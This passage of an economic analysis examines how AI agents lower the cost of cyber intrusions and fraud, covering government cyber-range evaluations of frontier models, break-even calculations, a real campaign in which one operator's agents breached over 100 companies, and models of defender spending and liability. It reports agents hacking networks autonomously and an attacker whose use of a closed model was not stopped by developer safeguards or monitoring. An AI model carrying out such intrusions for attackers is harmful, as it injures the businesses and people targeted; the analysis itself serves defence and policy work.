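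Open-weight models also suit criminals because nobody can monitor their use, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI found that the two open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag was four or five months on the short tasks and close to seven on the ranges, though AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. It also warns that it can't tell from these figures whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

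### A hardened network

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The mean would be a better measure of cost per success, and it could be higher than $168 if a few runs were very long.

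The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone using the public version against a real company would face the safeguards and possibly a security team, and would not have the head start.

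All 12 runs also attacked the same network, Zero Energy. The success rate there is probably high, since even a true rate of 78% would produce 12 successes in a row only about one time in twenty. But we can't infer from one network how many other companies the model could break into. Results were more mixed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs were substantially cheaper at the same price per token, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

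### Stealing from smart contracts

A simulated company has no money to steal, so AISI's tests measure costs but not income. Smart contracts are a rare case where researchers can measure both. The October 2025 scan by Xiao and colleagues cost $3,476, and the two flaws that GPT-5 found were worth only $218 more than that.

The profit depended heavily on timing. One flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak in June. Without that flaw, the scan would have lost more than $2,000. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, and an anonymous volunteer later rescued the money that the first had put at risk. A thief who scanned the same contracts a few weeks later might have spent $3,476 and found nothing.

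Xiao and colleagues expected costs to fall quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft dropped by 70%. That figure covers only successful runs, but nearly all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a better agent doesn't necessarily give up on those sooner. If the whole scan did become 70% cheaper, the profit would rise from $218 to roughly $2,650.

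*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models on 12 contracts that thieves were known to have robbed. Claude Mythos Preview broke into all 12, for simulated takings of $35 million. The takings of Anthropic's best models had been doubling every 0.7 months. These figures are a poor guide to profit, because the researchers already knew that each contract had a flaw and held money worth stealing. They leave out the cost of searching thousands of sound contracts, which used up most of the income in the earlier study. The doubling also can't continue for long on this set, because the model has no contracts left to break into.

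A different test in the same work better shows how improved models lower the cost per success. Given two hours for each of 898 known software flaws, Mythos Preview turned 157 into working attacks by the intended route, and Opus 4.6 turned 15. At these rates, Mythos Preview could cost ten times as much per attempt and still be slightly cheaper per success.

### Break-even takings

An attacker who uses an agent needs to take at least this much from the average paying victim:

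cost per run / chance that a run succeeds and pays

Break-even takings are the cost per success from the profit condition, without the set-up and monetisation costs. They equal the cost of a run divided by the chance that the agent gets in and the access then produces money. If an agent gets in half the time and, as in Verizon's data, 31% of victims pay a ransom, 15.5% of runs produce money. At $168 per run, break-even takings are about $1,080 per successful run.

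The table shows the takings needed to break even at other chances of success. The last row is the cost of 20 hours of expert labour at an assumed $60 an hour.

| Attempt | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 | $2.38 | $11.90 | $119 | $1,190 |
| GLM-5.2, $46 | $92 | $460 | $4,600 | $46,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, $168 | $336 | $1,680 | $16,800 | $168,000 |
| Human expert, $1,200 | $2,400 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |

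If one attempt in a hundred pays, the expert needs $120,000 from each paying victim to cover the cost of the attempts, while an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra needs $16,800. Many small firms could pay $16,800 but not $120,000. Like automated tailoring, the agent makes it worth attacking people who previously weren't worth the cost of labour.

The rows are comparable only if the chance of success is the same, which it usually isn't. A run with GPT-6.2 Astra costs 141 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so DeepSeek V4-Pro costs less per successful intrusion if it succeeds more than 1/141 as often. That seems likely for a neglected website but unlikely for a network like Zero Energy, which even GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break into.

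The assumed wage hardly affects the comparison with human labour. An expert would have to work for $8.40 an hour to complete The Last Ones for $168, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra spent on a more secure network. The agent's operator may not need to be an expert. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that people without expertise found very difficult in 2025, even with eight hours and a chatbot to help. With AI agents, such people can now solve all of them. The challenges are puzzles rather than real networks, but the results suggest that there are now more possible attackers and that each can do more.

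### What the prices leave out

The agent's computing may be a small part of what an intrusion costs. In The Last Ones, the attacker already has access to the network, but a real attacker has to find a way in or buy one. The brokers in Verizon's data asked about $700 for an ordinary user's access. Adding that to the agent's $168 brings the cost to $868 per attempt, so at a 10% chance of being paid, the payment needed to break even rises from $1,680 to $8,680. Making the agent free would lower that only to $7,000, so the attacker would save much more with an agent that could find its own way in.

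Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones, because a run against a well-defended company may use up its whole token budget and produce nothing. No test has measured how common such companies are. Attackers also need servers and someone to set up the agents and check their work, though one operator can spread these costs over many targets.

The attacker then has to turn the access into money. If a launderer charges 60% of the proceeds, as some in China do, the attacker has to steal 2.5 times as much to break even. Using an AI agent doesn't directly reduce this charge.

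The risk of arrest is harder to price. Suppose each intrusion carries a one in 10,000 chance of arrest, and the criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid prison. The risk then costs $50 per intrusion, as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. This cost doesn't necessarily fall when computing gets cheaper, and a criminal who attacks a hundred times as many companies gives the police a hundred times as many chances to find a mistake. A criminal in a country that doesn't prosecute attacks on foreigners may put the cost near zero.

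Some attackers pay less than the advertised price for computing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers use illegal resellers of access to AI models. An attacker who breaks into someone else's AI account pays nothing for the tokens, much as Storm's owners paid no rent for the computers that sent their spam.

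### One operator, more than 100 companies

The best figures from a real campaign come from a hacker who left his tools exposed on the internet. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) reports that people were using about two dozen copies of Cairn, a free program for running AI agents, for malicious activity. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found these copies and could watch them work. The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, began on September 25, 2026, and gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 shopping sites in four countries and had succeeded at more than 100 companies.

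Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. One attempt in twelve succeeded, so that is roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. At that pace, a person working full-time would have needed more than a year to break into 100 companies.

An attempt cost about a fortieth of GPT-6.2 Astra's $168, probably because breaking into a single website is much easier than taking over a hardened network. Access to a single website can also be worth much less. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, said the breached site was separate and held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the hacker had seen anything sensitive. Reuters couldn't establish how much data he took. If he could sell access at the $700 that brokers ask, selling it for one in every 14 break-ins would cover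 the cost of the tokens. But access to a support site may be unsellable, and nobody knows whether the campaign made money.

In Forlini (2026), *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran says the $50 figure "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation", and it does change the cost of getting in. The hacker broke into dozens of companies in three weeks using Claude Code as well as DeepSeek models, so safeguards and monitoring at a closed model's developer didn't stop him.

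Other campaigns have reached fewer organisations, but investigators know more about what some of the attackers took.

| Campaign | Organisations breached | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| One hacker with Claude Code, 2025 | At least 17 | Stolen data and ransom demands; payments unknown |
| Russian-speaking extortionists with Cursor, reported in August 2026 | 7 | Not reported |
| AI agents, reported in September 2026 | 25 | At least 600,000 stolen credit card records |
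| One hacker with Cairn, September and October 2026 | More than 100 | Unknown |

The last three cases come from Satter. They suggest that AI is doing more of the work in attacks than it did in 2025, but they can't show how fast such attacks are growing, because investigators find careless and prolific attackers first. Fagerland, for example, could see only operators who had left Cairn open to the internet.

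Forlini also describes an attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, whose founder said in October that an AI model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours straight. The attackers broke into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. Unlike in the Cairn campaign, individual victims clearly lost more than the $50 a break-in cost the Cairn hacker.

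### How much of the rise is due to AI

In November 2026, the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, though Martin's account of the post gives no count. The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. It found that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

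If AI mainly makes attempts cheaper, one would expect attacks that a person could also have carried out, so the lack of new weaknesses doesn't show that AI has made little difference. A forgotten flaw on an unimportant website may well be worth $4 to exploit, though it wasn't worth a day of an expert's time. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly said that attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

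Martin reports that the FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex, the attack program that the NCSC was seeing most. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5 that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning is good evidence that these campaigns exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are or what they cost their victims.

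Japan's data protection regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, about ten a day, and 1,256 for the year to March 2026, between three and four a day. The count excludes financial and telecommunications firms. The regulator counted many people more than once in the total of 260 million affected since April, which is about twice Japan's population.

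Some of these reports describe the same attack. When hackers break into a company that serves many others, each customer may have to file a report. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey that found a sharp rise in such cases. If half of the October reports came from attacks on providers with ten affected customers each, the 830 reports would represent about 457 attacks, or 29 a day. That is still nearly three times September's rate, even if no September reports overlapped. Double counting can explain part of the rise but probably not all of it.

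The number of attacks that involved AI is less clear. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, and the published statistics don't list these separately. Companies also report a breach when they discover it, which can be long after it happened. Heavy news coverage in October may have led more companies to check their systems.

A small number of operators could have caused the increase. The Cairn hacker attacked sites in Japan, the United States, Canada and Australia. If a quarter of his victims were Japanese and all of them reported it, he would account for about 25 reports. At September's pace, the regulator would have received about 160 reports in 16 days, so 27 hackers as active as he was could have produced the other 670. Each would have needed to spend only a few thousand dollars on computing, though this estimate doesn't prove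 that they caused the increase.

The way agents work may also distort the counts of reported incidents. The NCSC describes their attacks as easy to detect, so companies probably notice a larger share of them than of attacks by careful human intruders. Part of the rise in reports could therefore reflect attacks that are easier to detect. If agents become harder to detect, as the NCSC thinks they may, reports could fall while intrusions keep rising.

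## How much defenders should spend and who should pay

Under the standard economic model of security spending, if attempts become a hundred times as common, a company's security budget should grow by much less than a hundredfold, at least if attackers don't react to what the company does.

### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should pay to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should choose the z that maximises

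[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

In other words, it should stop when another dollar of spending prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb calculated the best amount to spend on security for two families of curves, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1). Each curve gives the chance that an attack succeeds after a company spends z, where v is the chance without that spending, and α and β measure how well the spending works. In both families, the best amount is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the second family, protecting very vulnerable information can cost more than it is worth. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend only if v is between about 10% and 70%.

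The 37% limit doesn't hold in general. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition raised the figure to nearly 100%. Fixed costs can also raise it. If the only protection on sale is a $4,500 product that removes an expected loss of $5,000, the company should buy it. Willemson also sees no reason to assume that real systems follow any of Gordon and Loeb's curves.

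### A hundred times as many attempts

Suppose a small company faces one attack a year, with a 5% chance of success and a loss of $100,000 if it succeeds. Its expected yearly loss is A = $5,000. Spending z reduces this to A/(1 + kz), with k = 0.001 per dollar, so the first $1,000 halves it. (This is Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, for which the best spending is at most 25% of the expected loss.) Spending and remaining loss add up to the least when

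1 + kz = √(kA)

| | One attack a year | 100 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no spending | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Best spending | $1,240 | $21,400 |
| Remaining loss | $2,240 | $22,400 |
| Total cost | $3,470 | $43,700 |

The company should spend about 17 times as much as before, and even then its remaining loss rises tenfold. If it kept its old budget, it would lose about $224,000 a year.

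The calculation assumes that the new attacks are as likely to succeed as the old one, that the company bears the whole loss, and that it cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that every successful attack costs another $100,000. This last assumption doesn't matter much, because the best spending is still about $18,700 if the company can suffer the loss only once a year.

The result depends more on k. If better attackers halve the effect of each dollar spent on defence, the best spending rises to $29,600 and the remaining loss to $31,600.

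### Deterrence and diversion

Besides blocking attacks, defensive spending can deter them by making them not worth attempting. An attacker who knows the chance of success p, the gain from success G and the cost per attempt C leaves a target alone when pG is less than C.

If the attacker would gain $10,000 from the company in the example and an attempt costs $200, he needs at least a 2% chance of success. The company can stop the attacks by spending just over $1,500 to push the chance below that, which is less than the $3,470 it would otherwise bear in spending and losses. If an attempt costs $2, the chance of success has to fall below 0.02%, which would take about $249,000. The company would do much better to give up on deterrence, spend $21,400 and accept the remaining losses.

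*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent condition: attacks on a defended target become unprofitable once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − C/G. In the example, that threshold rises from 98% to 99.98%. In simulations where agents on a grid copied their more successful neighbours, defenders formed clusters that suppressed attacks. But every agent in the model could both attack and defend, which fits rival states better than criminals and shops.

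Cheap attempts also reduce the benefit of being harder to attack than one's neighbour. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding against one company and a 4% chance against its neighbour. Only the neighbour is worth attacking at $200 per attempt, but both are at $2. The better-defended company still suffers only a quarter as many successful attacks, but it no longer escapes them.

### Weakest link or combined effort

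Someone who faces a determined individual attacker is only as safe as their weakest defence. A mass attacker, who can't tell in advance which people are careless, faces the combined effort of everyone he attacks. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, his profit is

(1 − D) × (sum of p × G over everyone attacked) − total cost

where D is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft after the victim's own defences have failed.

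Careless people can therefore free-ride on careful ones. Suppose an attack on a million people works on one in 10,000 and takes $1,000 from each victim, for a total of $100,000. At 20 cents per person, the attack would cost $200,000, so nobody attempts it and the 100 careless people are safe. At five cents, it costs $50,000, and all 100 lose money, though they are no more careless than before. If a bank stopped nine out of ten thefts, the attacker's income would fall to $10,000 and the attack would be unprofitable again. Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may be a bank's best investment, since it protects careful and careless customers alike.

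Some attacks remain too expensive even with AI. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker would then get into one account for every million people researched. At three cents per person, the price of automated research in the university phishing trial, breaking into that account would cost $30,000.

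Companies have less reason to rely on being one of many possible targets, because an AI agent can try many ways into the same network, as a determined human intruder would. If a company has ten possible entry points and each withstands 95% of attacks, an intruder who tries one gets in 5% of the time, while one who tries all ten gets in 40% of the time. Completely closing one entry point lowers the 40% only to 37%. For organisations that agents attack individually, the weakest-link view, that a network is only as secure as its least protected entry point, is becoming more accurate as attempts get cheaper.

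### When attackers respond

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model an attacker who reacts to the defender's budget. Their model is about AI systems, but the spending problem is general. The defender first decides how fast to find flaws and how fast to repair the system after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search for flaws. If the attacker finds one first, he earns money until the defender repairs the damage.

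It is not worth searching at all if

rate of finding flaws × rate of repair ≥ (attacker's gain per hour × search speed)/cost of searching

Halving the attacker's cost therefore doubles the protection needed to deter him. In the paper's numerical example, which uses arbitrary units, deterrence is worth buying when the attacker's cost is at least 0.6. At 0.6, deterrence costs the defender 2.58. If the attacker's cost falls to 0.25, deterrence would cost 4.99 by the paper's formulas, while the best plan that tolerates some attacks would cost 3.71, including losses from those attacks.

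Under that plan, attackers break in 58% of the time. A defender who could pay only for finding flaws would have just as many break-ins, but would spend more than twice as much time compromised on average, because faster repair shortens break-ins without preventing them. When the attacker's cost falls to 0.125, the defender should spend all the extra money on repair.

This advice depends on the attacker earning money by the hour. It suits a defender who worries about spying or stolen computing power. It is less useful against a thief who can empty an account within minutes or copy a customer database before anyone notices.

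*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a different response, in which the attacker uses AI both to strengthen his attacks and to evade defences. The more a company has invested in defences, the more he gains from learning to evade them, so defence spending can lead him to invest more. Companies should still defend themselves, but a dollar of defence achieves less than it would against an attacker who never adapts.

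Bono's main result concerns companies with several places to attack, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If R is the effect of a little more attacking effort divided by the effect of a little more defensive effort, attackers have the advantage when R is above 1. When a fixed security team has to cover N places, R at the start of the contest is

R = R₁ × N/(1 + γ(N − 1))

where R₁ is the ratio for a single place and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a warning in one place helps to detect attacks in the others. With R₁ = 0.2 and ten places, R is 2 if the team treats each place separately and 0.36 if γ is one half. Connecting the warnings moves the advantage from the attacker to the defender without a larger team.

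The same reasoning suggests that companies should share warnings with one another. Bono argues that they share too little, because most of the benefit goes to others, and spend too much on private defences that divert attackers to someone else. He doesn't derive this from the model. Cheaper attempts probably strengthen his argument about sharing, but they weaken the one about diversion, since an attacker who can afford to attack everyone doesn't have to choose between targets.

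### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use AI too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In their model, increased investment by both sides favours attackers when both spend little and defenders when both spend a lot.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × x × (1 − x) on average.

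| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

At first, better searching mostly helps attackers find flaws that defenders have overlooked. Later, defenders will have found nearly everything, provided they keep increasing their own effort and fix what they find. However, Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that real software keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws.

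Large technology companies use AI to find flaws and to fix them. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before the affected version came out. Google and Meta have also used language models to write fixes.

But according to Murphy and Stone, many attacks succeed long after a fix is available, because companies delay installing it, so the speed of writing fixes isn't what holds most organisations back.

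### Organisations that patch slowly

A published fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Models that are now far behind the best could already help with this. Murphy and Stone mention a researcher who used GPT-4 to turn a fix into a working attack, and one of the two did something similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exploiting several serious flaws within hours.

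Suppose attackers try a particular flaw at a company once every 100 days, and the company takes 60 days to fix it. It faces 0.6 attempts on average before the fix. If attempts become a hundred times as frequent, it faces 60, and it would have to install the fix within about 14 hours to get back to 0.6. Most organisations can't install fixes that quickly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

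Before attackers breached the credit reporting company Equifax in 2017, an audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems. When a serious software flaw was announced that March, Equifax's staff spent a few days installing the fix but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

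AI might have found the forgotten application, but Murphy and Stone expect such tools to reach slow organisations late, because each company has to fit them to its own mixture of old systems. AI that reviews or writes code is easier to adopt, since companies everywhere use the same programming languages. Murphy and Stone also expect that if attacks rise across the economy, many companies will try to hire from the same small pool of security staff at once. A company that waits for its first serious attack may then be unable to get protection quickly, even if it can pay for it.

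Faster protection for some companies may also lead to more attacks on the rest. Ransbotham and Mitra found that immediate disclosure of a flaw limits the volume of attacks on companies with a security service, because the services become more vigilant. They thought attackers might respond by concentrating on companies without one.

### Losses that fall on others

Many organisations that are slow to improve their security are acting rationally. Murphy and Stone argue that such companies could neglect security because attackers seldom targeted them, and because customers or the public bore much of the harm from the attacks that did happen. Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 for each person whose records the attackers took.

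In the earlier example with 100 attacks a year, a company that bears only a tenth of its losses would spend about $6,100 on defense instead of $21,400. The company would save money, but the total cost to everyone would rise from $43,700 to $76,800. Making the company liable for the whole loss would remove this incentive to underspend. Liability works less well if the company can't pay, or if nobody can trace the harm to a particular breach, as with reused passwords.

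Payment scams raise the same problem for banks. When a victim approves a transfer, the bank traditionally bears none of the loss, so it has little financial reason to stop the payment. Governments have started to change this in different ways.

| Place | Who pays | Does it cover payments the victim approved? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, since October 2024 | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each, up to £85,000 | Yes, for transfers within the UK |
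| Singapore, since December 2024 | The bank if it failed in a listed duty, otherwise the phone company if it did, otherwise the victim | No, only phishing that leads to payments the victim didn't approve |
| Australia, under a 2025 law | Banks, phone companies or online platforms that fail in their duties, which also face large fines | Yes, but with no automatic refund |
| European Union, under rules that negotiators agreed in November 2025 | The bank, if the scammer posed as the bank; a platform that left reported fraud online may have to repay the bank | Yes, in such cases |

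The British rule makes the receiving firm pay half of the victim's reimbursement, even though the victim isn't its customer. This gives the firm a reason to look for mule accounts, which the victim's bank can't inspect. In the first three months, firms returned 86% of the money lost in cases under the rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. That figure doesn't measure how much fraud the rule prevented.

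The evidence on prevention is mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to scams in which the victim approved the payment rose 12% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, while the number of cases fell 8%. The fall in cases could mean that banks are trying harder to prevent scams, but it could also have other causes. The rule doesn't cover money that victims move to their own cryptocurrency accounts before sending it to a scammer, so it may encourage scammers to use that route.

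### Whether refunds make victims careless

The usual objection to refunds is that people who expect their money back take less care. The British rule is meant to limit this by letting firms deduct up to £100 from a refund and refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people.

Carelessness has to increase a lot to outweigh a serious effort by the banks. If banks stop a share b of the scams that would have worked, and carelessness raises the number that would have worked by a share x, fraud still falls as long as

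(1 − b) × (1 + x) < 1

If banks stop half of the scams, customers' carelessness would have to more than double the number of scams for fraud to increase, but if banks stop only a tenth, a rise of about 11% is enough. The fall in British cases makes a large increase in carelessness unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Scammers spend months persuading many romance-baiting victims that they are making a sound investment, and people who don't suspect a scam probably aren't thinking about refunds.

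False claims may be a bigger problem. Someone could send money to an accomplice, say it was a scam and collect the refund. Florêncio and Herley described similar false claims for stolen passwords. Banks that have to refund approved payments will want to delay or question more of them, including payments by honest customers.

It also matters whether the party that pays can prevent the scam. A bank may see only the final transfer, while a social media company carried the advertisement or the months of messages that led to it. Under the British rule, the bank pays and the platform doesn't, so the platform has little financial reason to remove scammers. The Australian and European rules extend liability to platforms, which makes more sense if platforms can stop a scam more cheaply than banks can. But a platform that is liable only after someone reports a scam still has little reason to look for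 scams itself. If AI lets scammers replace a removed advertisement or account within minutes, many victims will have paid before anyone reports the new one.

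## How losses are distributed among victims

A refund moves a loss from the victim to a bank or platform, but it doesn't change how uneven the losses are. Most people who lose money to fraud lose a few hundred dollars, while a small number lose their savings. Cheaper attempts could affect these two groups differently.

### Frequency, severity and concentration

Total losses equal the number of cases (frequency) multiplied by the average loss per case (severity). Concentration is the share of the total that comes from the largest cases. Losses are heavy-tailed if a few very large cases make up much of the total.

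A small share of victims accounts for most of the reported losses from fraud against older Americans. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of the victims aged 60 and over who reported to the FTC had lost $100,000 or more. These 6,769 people accounted for 70% of the $3 billion total, or about $310,000 each. The other victims lost an average of about $8,500 each, though most reported losses were under $1,000 (Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026)). The mean for the whole group was about $26,600, more than 26 times the median.

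The mean and median loss can also move in opposite directions. Suppose 90 people lose $1,000 each in one year and ten lose $20,000 each. The next year, the same losses recur, but another 200 people lose $300 each to automated attacks and five more lose $500,000 each to fake investments. The median falls from $1,000 to $300, while the mean rises from $2,900 to about $9,300.

### If the break-even value fell a hundredfold

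The Pareto law is a common model of heavy tails. Here it means that the share of people from whom a thief could take more than x is proportional to 1/x^a. The smaller the exponent a, the more of the money is at the top. If attackers rob everyone above a break-even value b, the smallest amount that covers the cost of a success, then

- the number of victims is proportional to 1/b^a
- the average loss is b × a/(a − 1)
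- total losses are proportional to 1/b^(a − 1)

Suppose thieves rob 100 people when they need $100,000 from each victim, and the break-even value then falls to $1,000.

| Exponent | Break-even value | Victims | Average loss | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $100,000 | 100 | $1,100,000 | $110 million |
| 1.1 | $1,000 | 15,800 | $11,000 | $174 million |
| 1.5 | $100,000 | 100 | $300,000 | $30 million |
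| 1.5 | $1,000 | 100,000 | $3,000 | $300 million |

With an exponent of 1.1, the number of victims rises about 158-fold but total losses rise only about 1.6-fold, because the first 100 people held most of the money. With an exponent of 1.5, the number of victims rises a thousandfold and total losses rise tenfold. In both cases, the average loss falls to a hundredth of its previous level.

The figures for older Americans don't show which exponent is more realistic. If 6% of victims suffer 70% of the losses, the exponent should be about 1.15, but the average loss of $310,000 among those who lost at least $100,000 implies about 1.5. A true Pareto law would give the same exponent both ways, so the law is only a rough fit. If the break-even value fell a hundredfold, total losses would double with an exponent of 1.15 and rise ninefold with an exponent of 1.5.

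The example assumes that attackers can reach everyone above the break-even value, succeed equally often with rich and poor, and launder whatever they steal. It also assumes that nobody becomes more careful. Its biggest assumption is that the break-even value falls by the same proportion as the cost of an attempt. In the invented fraud at the start, the break-even value fell by only about 3%. With an exponent of 1.1, a fall of that size would add about 4% to the number of victims and almost nothing to total losses.

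All the new victims in the table lose less than $100,000. If cheaper attempts only lower the break-even value, the number of cases should rise and the average loss should fall, but the number of very large losses should not rise. Very large losses could become more common if scammers previously lacked the time to approach all the rich people worth attacking.

### What Americans report

The number of older Americans who reported losing at least $100,000 rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025. A lower break-even value can't explain this increase by itself. Software that helps scammers hold more conversations could, but so could more persuasive scams and the spread of cryptocurrency. The FTC says that victims' losses to some impostors are "often limited only by their available funds". Older people also have more to lose. Baby boomers hold about 51% of the nation's wealth, according to *New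 Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026).

The 2024 figures for all ages looked more like the effect of cheap attempts. The number of fraud reports to the FTC was stable, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, and total losses rose 25% to $12.5 billion. About 41% more people therefore reported losing money, and their average loss fell by about 11%. A change in who chooses to report could also produce these figures.

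The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records more than a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The averages below are losses divided by complaints, including complaints from people who lost nothing.

| Type of fraud | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2024 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 |
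| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | $137,100 | $129,200 | $123,000 |
| Romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 |
| Tech support | 37,560 | 47,794 | $24,600 | $40,700 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $23,400 | $24,600 |

Business email compromise and government impersonation fit the prediction of more cases and smaller losses. Romance and tech support scams don't, because both cases and average losses rose.

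The average loss to investment fraud among people aged 60 and over rose from about $194,000 in 2024 to $208,000 in 2025, while the average for everyone else fell from $123,000 to $91,500. Complaints rose steeply in both groups. Scammers may be reaching more people with modest savings while still taking very large sums from older people. But about a fifth of all complaints in 2025 gave no age, so part of the difference could come from changes in how many people stated their age.

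Across all crimes, the average loss rises from about $5,000 for people in their twenties to $38,500 for those aged 60 and over. According to the FTC, older adults were less likely than younger adults to report losing money in 2023, but those who did often lost much more. Their higher average loss therefore doesn't mean that they are easier to fool.

The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with an average loss of $39,900, almost twice the overall average of $20,700. Most of the gap is due to investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI and make up a larger share of the AI complaints. Without investment scams, the average loss is about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so neither comparison is reliable.

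### Two trends in British bank data

Card fraud in Britain most closely fits the pattern expected from cheap attempts, with more cases and a smaller average loss. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that cases rose from 1.8 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, while total losses fell 4% to £595 million. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

UK Finance explains the smaller losses differently. It says one-time codes and other checks limit what a thief can take from each card, though criminals get around them by tricking people into revealing the codes. The two explanations are compatible, since a thief who can take less from each card needs more cards, and cheap attempts make it practical to get them. Card use also grew, and fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent over the same nine years, so an individual payment became safer even as the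 number of cases doubled.

By contrast, the average loss seems to be rising in scams where the victim approves the payment. In 2025, cases rose 7% and total losses rose 19%, which UK Finance attributes to scammers persuading people to send larger sums. Over five years, however, the average loss fell.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, purchase scams | £606 | £672 |
| Average loss, investment scams | £13,372 | £14,873 |
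| Average loss, all approved payments | £2,721 | £2,324 |
| Purchase scams as a share of cases | 55% | 71% |

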